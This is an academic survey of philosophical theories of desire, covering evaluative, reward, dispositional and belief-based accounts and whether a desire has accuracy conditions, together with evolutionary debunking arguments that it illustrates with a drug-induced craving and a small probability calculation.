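Döring and Eker's example of Thomas is harder to answer. Thomas is reading and wants to go to the kitchen later to brew coffee, but he hasn't considered whether going would be good. A defender of the perceptual view might say that his standing desire is a disposition to have evaluative seemings. But he may have no such seemings before he gets up, so until then he would want something without anything seeming good to him. They conclude that the perceptual view is at best a theory of occurrent desires, and they think most intentional actions come from standing ones.

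One possible reply compares desire with belief. Döring and Eker are willing to treat standing beliefs as patterns of dispositions too. If Mira wrongly believes that there is lemonade in the fridge, her belief remains false while she sleeps, so a standing state can be inaccurate while its owner is experiencing nothing. Thomas's desire might be inaccurate in the same way if it includes a disposition for going to the kitchen to seem good to him. Döring and Eker deny that it has to include one. On their view, we can describe everything that wanting involves without mentioning goodness, so a desire has a satisfaction condition but no accuracy condition.

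They still have to explain what is wrong with Radioman. They argue that it wouldn't help to suppose that turning on radios seems good to him for its own sake, because he would be just as bizarre and we would also wonder why it seemed good to him. They suggest that he may lack the usual connection between wanting and planning. When we want something, we are disposed to form long-term intentions about it, fit these into our other plans, and adopt policies, but we plan *around* a compulsive urge. On this view, Radioman has a desire with an absurd goal if he arranges his week so as to reach more radios, but only an urge if it keeps interrupting what he set out to do.

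In their introduction, Lauria and Deonna ask whether having a policy of turning on radios would make a person less puzzling. They distinguish the oddness of an action from its justification. If it seems good to Radiowoman that radios are on, it might be irrational for her to leave them off, however strange her taste. Döring and Eker are right that appealing to goodness doesn't make her action less odd, but appealing to planning doesn't either.

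### Treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder proposed another theory in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. They hold that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that they use "reward" in a technical sense, for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system keeps computing how much reward you are receiving and how much to expect next. If you receive more than it predicted, it produces a positive learning signal and you become more likely to repeat what you did, or less likely if you receive less.

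In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. The partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward for him and he wants it, probably because he wants his partner's approval. He can want the smile even when he isn't thinking about it. His standing desire is a way his reward system is organised, so that representing the smile would help produce the signal, just as pressing a switch would light the bulb connected to it.

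On this theory, Radioman doesn't want to turn on radios, because he is merely disposed to do so. But as Pober notes, we could add the right learning signals to the story. The theory would then seem to imply that Radioman wants to turn them on, though he would presumably be just as baffled by his behaviour.

On the original reward theory, desires have no accuracy conditions. If Juan's brain treats a smile as a reward, that makes the smile a reward for him, so his brain can't be mistaken about whether the smile is a reward.

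Pober's revision instead identifies desires with the reward system's *expectation* of reward. He introduces the change with the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. If her reward system was already set up to treat the taste as a reward, the original theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along. On the revised theory, she started wanting them only when her reward system began to expect something good from them.

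Expectations can be wrong. Pober reports that the reward systems of addicts consistently predict more reward than the drug delivers. If those predictions are desires, an addict's desire for the drug is inaccurate in a fairly straightforward sense. But it is inaccurate about reward and not about value. If the drug delivered exactly as much reward as the system predicted, the desire would be accurate in this sense even if the drug was ruining the addict's life. (Pober defines the reward system by what it computes, so a theory of this kind might also apply to some machines.)

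### Believing that there is a reason

Gregory's desire-as-belief gives desires the clearest accuracy conditions of any of these theories. If wanting something is believing that you have a reason to bring it about, your desire is false when you have no such reason. According to a review in *Mind*, Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) compares wanting with disbelieving. Disbelieving that it is raining is just believing that it isn't raining, not taking a special attitude to rain. Gregory thinks that "wanting" likewise names an ordinary belief with a certain content.

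Only beliefs about your own reasons count as desires. You can judge that Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, for example, without wanting anything. The belief must also dispose you to act. The state therefore has both directions of fit, since it is correct only if it represents the world accurately, and it also disposes you to change the world.

Besides his argument from rational action, Gregory has an argument from motivation:

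1. Only desires motivate people, in combination with beliefs about how to get what they want.
2. Beliefs about our own reasons can motivate us.
3. So those beliefs are desires.

The reviewer doubts the first premise. Kunal is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but he goes because he thinks he has most reason to. Gregory could insist that Kunal wants to help after all. The reviewer replies that this is tempting only if we already accept that desire alone motivates us.

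Cases of desire without the belief are more damaging. The reviewer imagines a man who has been working in fierce sun and sees a vat of red paint. Its creamy texture reminds him of a strawberry smoothie, which he loves, and he feels strongly inclined to drink it. He knows it would taste awful and believes he has no reason to drink it. Unlike McCormack's Ruth, who is baffled by her desire for paint, he can say what attracts him. On Gregory's view, a strong desire is a belief in a weighty reason, so the man would have to believe both that he has a weighty reason to drink the paint and that he has none.

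Gregory points out that people often have inconsistent beliefs. For example, an ascetic may think that pleasure gives us no significant reasons and still believe that he has a reason to enjoy a particular pleasure. But the ascetic has failed to apply a general principle to one case, which is easy to do, whereas the man with the paint would be contradicting himself about a single vat.

In *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, Shaw (2020) describes a similar case. Tom wants a slice of cake only for its chocolate coating, since the sponge looks dry. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and accepts that the coating now counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. Gregory has said that a heroin addict in a similar position has a primitive compulsion, not a desire. Shaw thinks it would be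 special pleading to say the same of Tom, because his inclination is an ordinary appetite that conflicts with his judgement.

### Representing what ought to be

In his own chapter of the collection, Federico Lauria argues that to want something is to represent it as what ought to be. He places the "ought" in the attitude rather than the content, so Mira's craving is still only about drinking the lemonade.

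Lauria thinks that goodness can't explain why a desire ends once we believe we have what we wanted. When Sam says "I want to see Niagara Falls" while standing in front of the falls, his friend Mary is baffled, because he is already looking at them. Other positive evaluations don't end this way, and being happy about something even requires believing that it is the case. Lauria thinks that an "ought" explains this better, but this isn't obvious, since things are sometimes already as they ought to be.

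Lauria also uses satisfaction and correctness to make the metaphor of direction of fit more exact. A belief is satisfied when its content obtains, which is also when it is correct. A desire can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Lauria proposes that when the two conditions are the same, the mind is supposed to fit the world, and that otherwise the world is supposed to fit the mind. He then argues that evaluations have the same direction of fit as beliefs, because an evaluation is both satisfied and correct just when its object is good. If he is right, desires aren't evaluations.

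This argument may work against theories that put goodness in the content of desire, but not against Tenenbaum's, which puts it in the attitude. On his view, Mira's craving is satisfied if she drinks the lemonade and correct if drinking it is good, so his theory passes Lauria's test in the same way as Lauria's own.

Lauria's theory also implies a stricter standard of correctness than Oddie's or Gregory's. Suppose again that the lemonade tastes lovely and will keep Mira awake all night. It is good in some way, and she has some reason to drink it, so her desire is accurate according to both Oddie and Gregory. But it may be false that she *ought* to drink it, in which case her desire is incorrect according to Lauria. Since he puts the "ought" in the attitude, he also faces Tenenbaum's problem of showing that an incorrect desire misrepresents anything.

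### How irrational is a stubborn craving?

Suppose Mira is convinced that there is nothing good about the lemonade and still craves it. Philosophers of emotion discuss a similar conflict in people who are afraid of flying but sincerely believe that it is safe. Grzankowski (2021), in *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire*, takes a puzzle from the literature on emotion and applies it to the view that desires are beliefs about what is good and to the view that they are perceptions of it. With a craving in place of the fear, the puzzle runs like this:

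1. There is something irrational about craving a thing while believing that it is in no way good.
2. If the craving is a belief that the lemonade is good, Mira believes a flat contradiction. That makes her more irrational than people with stubborn cravings usually are.
3. If the craving is a perception of the lemonade as good, she is like someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal. Nobody is irrational for that, so Mira isn't irrational at all.
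4. So the belief view makes her too irrational, and the perceptual view doesn't make her irrational enough.

A defender of the perceptual view could reject the first step and say that Mira is at fault only if she acts on the craving. McCormack's answer is that a desire can be irrational because it doesn't cohere with the rest of a person's mind, or because the capacity that produced it has misfired. But the illusion also conflicts with what the person believes, and we don't call it irrational.

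Grzankowski thinks a promising solution would not rely on contradictory contents. For example, we might say that an illusion doesn't interfere with what people do, whereas a craving makes them ready to pursue something they have rejected. The fault would then be the clash between Mira's readiness to act and her judgement. Someone like Döring or Eker could also recognise this fault, since it doesn't require the craving to represent the lemonade as good. The puzzle may therefore give the dispositional view some indirect support.

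### Reasoning ourselves out of a desire

Gregory argues that desires can't be appearances because they respond to evidence, as beliefs do. For example, you might want a cup of coffee, then stop wanting it when you remember that it would be your third before noon and would make you sick. He thinks the point of appearances is that they survive deliberation and testimony, as when the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal however much you reflect.

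Beliefs sometimes change how things look. If you hear that there are snakes nearby, vines may start to look like snakes. But Gregory says that hearing there are *no* snakes nearby might have the same effect, because any mention of snakes puts you on edge. What you hear causes the vines to look that way without giving you a reason for it, whereas you could give a good reason for no longer wanting the coffee.

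McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, proposes that desires respond to evidence indirectly. Before you can want coffee, you need some idea of what it is like, such as its warmth, flavour and effects, which you get from beliefs, memories and imagination. An affective capacity to discriminate value then picks out what is good in the coffee as you conceive it. If you remember that you have just brushed your teeth, you imagine coffee mixed with mint, and it no longer appeals to you. Similarly, a vegan who learns that marshmallows contain gelatine may be repelled by them at once.

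McCormack argues that perception works this way too. In one example, Giulia and Valentina are walking through a forest with only one species of eucalyptus. Its saplings have round leaves and its mature trees have long ones. Giulia sees two kinds of tree until Valentina explains this, and then she sees the round-leaved trees as young versions of the others. Unlike the talk of snakes, the explanation changes how the trees look in a way that makes sense. But McCormack acknowledges some controversy over whether people can literally see what kind of tree something is. An opponent could say that the trees still look the same to Giulia and that she has only changed her mind about them.

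The capacity can also operate independently of our beliefs, which helps explain why some cravings persist. It may not register how mint changes the taste of coffee. Pleasure may trigger it more easily than other goods do. A combination of features may also trigger it wrongly, as the fins mislead the eye. McCormack thinks Gregory has more trouble explaining stubborn desires. If desires were beliefs about reasons, we should expect people to revise them as promptly as their other beliefs, and we don't. Gregory can reply that people have stubborn beliefs too, so he has to explain only a difference of degree.

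The two accounts differ on what should happen to a desire when you learn that its object is no good but learn nothing else about it. Suppose a friend whose judgement you trust tells you only that a certain restaurant isn't worth visiting. If, as Gregory holds, your desire to go is a belief that you have a reason to go, it ought to weaken straight away. On McCormack's account it could easily survive, because you still conceive of the food and the room as you did before. Remarks like this often put people off, which seems to favour Gregory, but McCormack could reply that people are put off because they start to imagine bad food. Because McCormack can reply this way, the account is hard to test.

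### Biological function

Shaw asks how desires that simply come over us, such as a desire for something sweet, can make it rational to act. If they do so by being beliefs about reasons, or perceptions of reasons, then they can do so only for someone who has the concept of a reason. But Uma, a young child who wants the ice cream at a restaurant, seems to choose as sensibly as an adult would. Shaw thinks Tenenbaum's theory avoids this problem but doesn't explain the difference between presenting eating ice cream as good and presenting it as true that eating ice cream is good.

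Shaw's answer appeals to biological function. Roughly, a trait's function is what it did in the past that explains why it exists now. The mechanisms that produce our desires exist because they moved our ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate. They still work by directing our attention and reasoning. If you pass some ripe strawberries and want them, your attention keeps returning to their plump red flesh, and you feel an impulse to treat this as a reason to eat them. You don't have to think *that* it is a reason, so Uma can have this impulse too.

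Shaw assumes that we have prudential reasons to eat, drink and fulfil other basic biological functions. If so, the mechanisms give us a competence to respond to some of our reasons, comparable to an archer's skill at hitting a target. Like a good archer who sometimes misses, a competent person sometimes responds to what only appears to be a reason. This lets Shaw say that basic desires present things as favoured in the sense that their function is to direct us towards what we have reason to pursue, just as perceptions present things as true in the sense that their function is to represent the world accurately.

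The argument depends heavily on the assumption about prudential reasons, since a mechanism could have helped our ancestors to reproduce without helping them to live well. Even if we grant the assumption, a desire that fails in its function need not be inaccurate, just as a heart that beats irregularly fails in its function without misrepresenting anything. In Shaw's comparison, perception has the function of representing, whereas desire has the function of motivating. Shaw therefore needs a further argument that desires motivate us by representing things as favoured. Tom's case provides some support for this, because he is right about the cake and what it would do to him but still feels drawn to treat the chocolate as a reason to eat the cake, when it isn't one.

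### Accuracy without perception

If Gregory is right that desires respond to evidence too well to be perceptions, they are beliefs, and beliefs can be false. His objection therefore counts only against the comparison with perception. The same goes for Grzankowski's puzzle, because a craving would have an accuracy condition on either of the views it targets. The example of Thomas shows that wanting isn't always an experience, but a sleeping person's beliefs aren't experiences either. The examples of Mozart, Obama and Pollyanna show that things can seem good to us without our wanting them, but that doesn't make it less likely that the things we want seem good to us.

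Theories that explain wanting without mentioning value threaten the claim that desires have accuracy conditions. Döring and Eker explain wanting by dispositions to act and plan, and Schroeder explains it by a kind of learning. If either explanation is complete, Mira's craving is neither accurate nor inaccurate about the lemonade's value.

The man with the paint might seem to show that these explanations leave something out, but a dispositional theorist has a possible reply. The *Mind* reviewer of *Desire as Belief* thinks the man knows that his experience is misleading, much as we know that a ventriloquist's puppet isn't really talking. If so, at least one of his mental states is inaccurate. The dispositional theorist can say that he is mistaken only about the flavour, because the paint looks as if it would taste of strawberries. His desire to drink it could be a separate state that isn't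 mistaken about anything.

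## Whether learning a desire's origin can discredit it, 2006 to 2026

If the perceptual view is right, Mira's craving consists in the lemonade's seeming good to her, and the tablet she started taking last week gives her a reason to distrust that appearance. But people like sugar largely because ancestors who sought it out left more descendants. If learning about the tablet can discredit Mira's craving, learning about evolution might discredit a great many human desires.

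### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses evolution to argue against realism, which she defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She counts desires among these attitudes, along with approval and disapproval, judgements about what is good, and unreflective tendencies to experience one thing as counting in favour of another.

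Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that kindness deserves kindness in return. Creatures could in principle think instead that altruists ought to be punished, or that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Natural selection readily explains why we don't. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead, for example, would run off cliffs. She adds that chimpanzees seem to share some of our tendencies, since they apparently experience another chimpanzee's help as calling for help in return.

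Street doubts that natural selection worked on judgements directly. Whether someone accepts that we ought to help those who help us probably depends more on upbringing than on genes. She suggests that our ancestors inherited "basic evaluative tendencies", wordless tendencies to experience something as called for. A bird that feels a pull towards feeding its chicks may have a primitive form of such a tendency. These tendencies are very close to what Stampe and Oddie mean by desires, and to what Hawkins describes in the toddler for whom drinking the juice makes sense. If Street is right, evolution shaped states like desires first, and many of our judgements are later endorsements of them.

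A realist has to explain how this history is related to the independent truths about value. One option is to deny any relation. But then selection shaped our attitudes without regard to what is good, and it would take extraordinary luck for them to match those truths. Street thinks this leads to an implausible scepticism on which most of our value judgements are mistaken.

The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths about value. Street rejects this on scientific grounds. Birds that feel called on to feed their chicks have more descendants because fed chicks survive. Saying that feeding chicks is also good, and that the birds detected its goodness, adds nothing to this explanation.

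Street thinks that our value judgements would be unjustified if realism were true, and she takes this as a reason to give up realism rather than the judgements. On the antirealist views she prefers, what is good depends on our attitudes, so whatever shaped our attitudes also helped shape what is good. She warns that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and presents her argument as showing what would follow if they are roughly right.

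### Kahane's schema

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the more direct argument from a belief's origin to the conclusion that the belief is unjustified. The argument's causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. Its epistemic premise is that this process is off-track, meaning that it does not track the truth.

The causal premise requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that would track the truth. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease started Marx thinking about alienation, that wouldn't discredit his views if he came to hold them because of good arguments. Kahane therefore thinks that debunking matters most where we have no further reasons to give, as with the intuition that pain is bad in itself.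 Mira's craving is similar. She can say that the lemonade is cold and sweet, but if asked what is so good about that, she will soon have nothing to add except that it appeals to her.

Both sides of a disagreement can be discredited in this way. Suppose Mira's sister was once sick after drinking lemonade and has found it disgusting ever since. Her disgust is no better evidence about the lemonade than Mira's craving, and discrediting one doesn't vindicate the other.

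Kahane's schema is about beliefs. Applying it to a desire understood as a seeming requires an extra step between the cause and the belief. The tablet explains why the lemonade seems good to Mira, and when she learns about the tablet, only this seeming stops supporting her belief that the lemonade is good. The conclusion is therefore weaker than Kahane's, because she might have other support for the belief, such as advice from her doctor.

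Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking presupposes objectivism about value, because if nothing is good apart from our attitudes, there are no independent truths that evolution could have led us to miss. This is plausible about evolution, which shaped our attitudes as a whole, but less plausible about a single craving. Street describes an antirealist view on which a person has a reason if she would judge that she had it once reflection had brought all her evaluative judgements into balance. If Mira would disown the craving on reflection, this view doesn't imply that the lemonade is good merely because a tablet made her want it. She can therefore discredit the craving without being a realist, as long as the goodness of the drink doesn't depend on the craving.

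Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use evolutionary explanations against particular moral intuitions, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Kahane's other worry is that if selection doesn't track value, a parallel argument threatens our evaluative beliefs in general, including those Singer and Greene want to keep. Mira's tablet doesn't raise this problem, because she can compare this week's craving with her cravings from before she took it, and she has plenty of other desires and beliefs to rely on.

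### The craving in numbers

A small calculation shows how much the news about the tablet should change Mira's mind. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose that before she notices any craving, she thinks the probability that a lemonade would be good for her is 0.5. If it would be good, she will crave it with probability 0.9. If it wouldn't, she will crave it with probability 0.3. Once she notices the craving, the probability that the drink would be good is:

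(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The craving is decent evidence because it is three times as likely if the drink would be good as if it wouldn't. The pharmacist then tells Mira that anyone who takes the tablet will crave lemonade with probability 0.9, whether or not the drink would be good. The craving is no longer evidence either way, so the probability that the drink would be good returns to 0.5. If Mira thinks there is only an even chance that she is taking the tablet, because the pharmacist may have the wrong customer, the probability falls between 0.5 and its value before the pharmacist told her about the tablet.

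| What Mira thinks about the cause | Chance of craving if the drink is good | Chance of craving if it isn't | Probability that the drink is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary craving | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| An even chance of the tablet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Certainly the tablet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The news only removes the craving's support for her belief, so the probability never drops below where it started. If her dentist had already persuaded her that the probability was 0.2, the craving would have raised it and the news would have brought it back to 0.2.

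The tablet also doesn't make Mira miss any good drinks. She still craves those with probability 0.9, but she now craves the useless ones just as often. The strength of her craving might still provide some evidence. If everyone on the tablet craves sugar, but those with low blood sugar crave it more, then an unusually strong craving is still a sign of low blood sugar.

The evolutionary argument is harder to fit into the calculation. Mira's 0.5 probably came from years of wanting drinks and enjoying them. If the argument discredits all of those experiences too, it removes the evidence for the 0.5, and she has no obvious figure to go back to.

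### Belief or craving?

After the pharmacist's news, Mira is less confident that the lemonade would be good, but she may want it as much as before. It isn't clear that the news has discredited her craving at all.

On a common view, a seeming needs no justification itself. Philosophers such as Michael Huemer hold that if something seems to be so, you have some justification for believing it unless you have grounds for doubt. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) likewise assumes that we may rely on our moral intuitions until we meet a defeater, which is a reason to withhold a belief we would otherwise be justified in holding. The pharmacist's news is an undercutting defeater. A blood test showing that Mira's sugar is already too high would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the contrary. On this view, Mira would do nothing wrong if she had either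 defeater and still craved lemonade.

Kahane makes a similar distinction when he discusses a common preference: people would rather have a severe pain behind them than a milder one still to come. Derek Parfit thought this preference irrational and noted that it has an obvious evolutionary explanation. But he thought the explanation undermines only one argument for the preference, that it must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane thinks the explanation can also leave us unjustified in *believing* that the preference is justified, but he agrees that it doesn't show the preference itself to be unjustified.

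Susanna Siegel rejects the assumption that experiences are beyond rational criticism. In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) she discusses Jill, who suspects for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. The suspicion makes his face look angry to her when she meets him, and she takes this as confirmation. If experiences never needed justification, Jill would have turned a groundless suspicion into a well-supported belief just by looking at Jack. Siegel argues that the experience depends on the suspicion roughly as a conclusion depends on a premise, and is no better founded.

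Desires can arise in this way too. Kahane mentions a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. If his interruptions seem charming to her because she is already convinced that he can do no wrong, their apparent charm is not new evidence in his favour. Similarly, Mira might crave a vitamin drink because she believed an advertisement that she had no reason to trust. On Siegel's view, we could criticise both the craving and any beliefs she formed because of it.

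But the sugar craving doesn't fit this pattern. The tablet acts on Mira's body and not through anything she thinks, so it is hard to see the craving as a conclusion she has drawn. The same goes for an inherited liking for sugar. Siegel's view therefore extends criticism from beliefs to desires mainly where a person's own outlook produced the desire. It doesn't obviously support calling a desire irrational because chemistry or evolution produced it.

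The two views also disagree about what learning the origin does. On the common view, Mira was justified in trusting her craving until the pharmacist spoke to her. Siegel would say Jill was never justified in trusting how Jack looked, whether or not she finds out why he looked that way. Siegel's verdict seems right, but the calculation can't reproduce it as it stands, because it includes only what the person already thinks about the cause.

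### Causes near and far

Mogensen thinks arguments from natural selection do less damage to moral beliefs than their defenders suppose. Part of his case relies on biologists' distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. For example, black-headed gulls remove empty eggshells from their nests. The ultimate cause is that the white lining of the shells attracts predators, so ancestral gulls that removed them lost fewer chicks. The proximate causes operate within a gull's lifetime and include whatever triggers the behaviour. The two explanations don't compete, and Mogensen complains that people who argue about debunking have sometimes forgotten this.

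This distinction explains why the tablet discredits Mira's craving much more than its evolutionary history does. Selection explains why humans crave sugar without reference to whether this lemonade would be good for Mira this afternoon. But the full explanation of her craving might still include something that bears on that. Low blood sugar, for example, might both set off the craving and make the drink good for her, as Stampe's causal theory would require of a faithful craving. The tablet discredits the craving because it replaces low blood sugar as the immediate cause. A distant cause matters to Mira only if she can learn something from it about how her cravings work now.

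Street could object that this assumes raising low blood sugar is good, a value judgement that selection would have given us anyway. That is a fair defence of the global argument, but it is no longer specific to Mira's craving.

Mogensen thinks a different evolutionary argument succeeds. Whales have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that flexed their spines up and down as they ran. Fish, whose ancestors never did this, have vertical tails, and neither design is better suited to the sea. If our moral outlook depends on similar accidents of ancestry, creatures with different ancestors could have ended up with a different outlook and been just as entitled to it. Mogensen worries about this disagreement and why we should trust our intuitions over theirs.

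Disagreement is less of a threat to ordinary appetites than to desires that concern other people. Lemonade might not seem good to an intelligent creature descended from cats, but it might not be good for that creature either, so the creature needn't disagree with Mira about anything. A creature descended from solitary animals, however, might feel no wish to relieve a stranger's pain. If relieving the pain is good whoever the stranger is, then this creature is missing something, and we would have to explain why we are better placed to see it.

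### If desires represent adaptive value

These arguments assume that a desire represents its object as *good*. Peter Carruthers thinks desires represent something biologists could measure. His *Pleasure and Desire* summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, where he argues that pleasure represents adaptive value and displeasure adaptive disvalue.

On Carruthers's account, when Mira imagines drinking the lemonade, networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure. The pleasure becomes part of her representation of the drink, and that representation is her desire. She doesn't need the concept of adaptive value. To her, pleasure is just a quality that comes in degrees. But he thinks that pleasure plays its role in learning and decision-making because it carries information about adaptive value, and that this gives it correctness conditions.

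He concludes that desires represent the options correctly or incorrectly, and that philosophers are wrong to say the world is supposed to fit them. In his view, the world is supposed to fit our intentions. He makes an exception for the urge to act that forms part of a desire, because that urge does aim to change the world. Someone who had only the urge, with no pleasure in the prospect, would resemble Quinn's man with the radios.

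If Carruthers is right, natural selection isn't off-track about what desires represent. Selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, so a system it shaped to register adaptive value should do so fairly well, at least in conditions like those in which it evolved. The evolutionary version of the argument therefore fails at the epistemic premise. The version about the tablet still works, because the tablet produces the craving whether or not sugar would have any adaptive value for Mira. Some modern food may resemble the tablet in this respect. Carruthers cites Small and DiFeliceantonio, who argued in 2019 that processed foods make the gut's signals to the brain about food less accurate.

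However, even if Mira's craving is accurate about adaptive value, it doesn't show whether the lemonade would be good, which is what she wanted to know. A jealous man's wish to keep his wife away from other men might be adaptive without being good in any way. To infer goodness from adaptive value, Mira needs a further belief about how the two are related, just as Shaw needed to assume that we have prudential reasons to fulfil our biological functions. A debunker can accept everything Carruthers says about desires and still direct the argument at this belief, since selection would have inclined us to think adaptive things good whether or not they were.

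Carruthers offers a good defence of desires as sources of biological information, but does not defend the kind of accuracy Oddie had in mind.

### How a realist can answer

In 2005 Oddie defended a realism on which the goodness of things helps cause our desires for them. This commits him to something like the option Street rejects on scientific grounds. He would need to show that goodness affects what creatures come to want, beyond the effects of the nourishment and safety that biologists already cite.

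Other realists hope to do without that claim. Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, combine objective values with the view that emotions are perceptions of value. Admiration for a friend represents her as admirable, and it is accurate if she is. If your admiration leads you to believe that she is admirable, your belief is justified unless you have reason to distrust the admiration. They extend this to goodness in general by saying that something is good in some respect if a positive emotion towards it is appropriate. Their view is about emotions, but a defender of the perceptual view could say something similar about desires.

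Following Hume, they also say that we find out which feelings to distrust by comparing our responses at different times and in different conditions, and with other people's. We learn to correct for the effects of distance this way, for example. Mira could test her craving in the same way. She would notice that it started with the tablets, and that friends who don't take them find the lemonade far too sweet.

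But if natural selection had distorted all our responses in the same direction, they would agree with each other and still be wrong, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the bias. Rossi and Tappolet therefore need a separate answer to the evolutionary argument, and they propose a new version of the third-factor argument.

David Enoch gave a well-known argument of this kind. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led us to value things that help us survive, so the things we value tend to be good, even though their goodness didn't cause our attitudes and our attitudes didn't make them good. Survival is the third factor, which links our attitudes to what is good. In the calculation, Mira could be three times as likely to crave a good drink as a useless one without the drink's goodness helping to cause her craving.

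The obvious objection to the third-factor argument is that it starts from the kind of value judgement that is in question. Creatures that had evolved to value their rivals' deaths could assume that such deaths are good and conclude, by the same reasoning, that their desires match the good. A realist can answer that we can't check our eyesight without using our senses either. This answer only partly helps, because biologists mention the objects that eyes detect when they explain why animals evolved eyes, but can explain why animals want food without mentioning that eating is good. The argument shows that a realist's beliefs about value can fit with evolutionary theory, but it gives no independent reason to think those beliefs are true.

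### Hazlett on desires that are knowledge

In *The epistemology of desire and the problem of nihilism*, Allan Hazlett (2024) argues that goodness is the correctness condition for desire, just as truth is for belief, so desires, like beliefs, can be justified or unjustified and can amount to knowledge. He takes the comparison with truth from Anscombe, according to his department's summary of the book (WashU, *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*). If he is right, learning the origin of Mira's craving might discredit the craving as well as the belief she bases on it.

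In an earlier article, *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge* (2021), Hazlett takes knowledge to be "apt mental representation". A representation is usually called apt if it is accurate because of the person's competence. He argues that someone can know a thing's goodness in this way without believing that it is good. Suppose Mira's blood sugar is low and a healthy appetite makes her want a sweet drink, but she believes, from something she read, that sugar never does anyone any good. Her desire could then be knowledge even though her belief is false.

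The tablet prevents this. A craving it produces can be accurate only by luck, so hers wasn't knowledge even before she spoke to the pharmacist.

It is less clear that Mira would be *irrational* to go on craving the lemonade. Gregory (2026), reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Hazlett wants to retain, in some form, the principle that it is irrational to have an attitude you believe to be inaccurate. But the pharmacist hasn't shown Mira that her craving is inaccurate. On the figures above, there is still an even chance that the drink would be good. To call her irrational, we would need the stronger principle that it is irrational to keep an attitude once you have no grounds for thinking it accurate. That is plausible for beliefs. If you learn that the forecast you relied on was for another city, you should stop believing that it will rain. It is harder to accept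 for desires, because people don't usually need evidence to be entitled to want a drink.

### Goodness as the standard for desire

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Hazlett's accuracy condition: a desire is accurate if and only if, and because, its object is good, and inaccurate if and only if, and because, its object is *bad*. Hazlett also thinks that accurate desires have the right strength, so you should want world peace more than you want custard tarts.

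Hazlett denies that desires are beliefs about what is good. To believe that the lemonade is good, Mira must use the concept of goodness, but she can want it without using that concept. He must then explain how goodness can make her desire accurate if the desire isn't about goodness. He answers by comparing desires to beliefs, as Tenenbaum also does. Truth makes beliefs accurate, he argues, even though most beliefs aren't about truth.

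Gregory doubts that the comparison helps. We can say, without mentioning truth, that the belief that it is raining is accurate if and only if it is raining. The belief's accuracy condition is then the same as its content, so belief is not a model for a state whose accuracy condition goes beyond its content. If Hazlett insisted that we have to mention truth, we should presumably mention it for desires too, and say that a desire is accurate if and only if it is *true* that its object is good. Goodness would then be part of what has to be true, and no longer the counterpart of truth.

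Even if Gregory is right about this, a desire's origin could still discredit it on Hazlett's view. Kahane's schema, with its extra step, requires desires to represent things as good, because it concerns what they support. But suppose that desires merely *ought* to match the good, and that nothing seems good to Mira when she wants lemonade. We could still ask whether her desire matches the good because her appetite is working well or because she got lucky. The tablet would show that any match was luck, even though she had never used her craving as evidence for anything.

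### Wanting things when nothing matters

The second half of Hazlett's book is about nihilism, which he understands as the view that nothing is good or bad. Three claims that look plausible separately are hard to combine:

1. Goodness makes desires accurate.
2. It is irrational to have an attitude that you believe to be inaccurate.
3. A nihilist isn't irrational to want some things.

Humeans solve the puzzle by denying that desires have accuracy conditions. Hazlett instead argues that, on his condition, a desire for something neither good nor bad is neither accurate nor inaccurate. A nihilist thinks everything is neutral, so she needn't regard any of her desires as inaccurate, and she can want a lemonade without being irrational.

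Unlike a nihilist, someone who accepts the sceptical side of Street's dilemma thinks that some things are good and others bad, but she also thinks that evolution has left her unable to tell which are which. For all she knows, any of her desires might be inaccurate. On Hazlett's view, she therefore has more to worry about than the nihilist. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two bottles contains poison is worse off than someone who knows that both contain water.

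Gregory objects that the arguments for nihilism, if they work, apply to everything normative. Facts about what we ought to do or what is irrational are as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as goodness is. A thorough nihilist thinks that nothing is irrational, including her own desires. If so, the puzzle can be solved easily without a gap.

Gregory also argues that the gap is implausible. His example is a menu of pizzas that runs by small steps from delightful to disgusting. A plain margherita is modestly good, so a modest desire for it is accurate, and a much stronger or weaker one would be a mistake. With enough slices of banana, the pizza becomes exactly neutral, and Hazlett has to say that you may now want it as much or as little as you like without making a mistake. One more slice makes the pizza slightly bad, and suddenly only a slight aversion is accurate. Gregory also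 suspects that where we put the neutral point on the scale is largely arbitrary, in which case very little should depend on it.

Hazlett could remove the jump by saying that neutral things merit neither desire nor aversion. But then a nihilist who wants anything would want it more than it merits, so all her desires would be inaccurate and the original puzzle would return.

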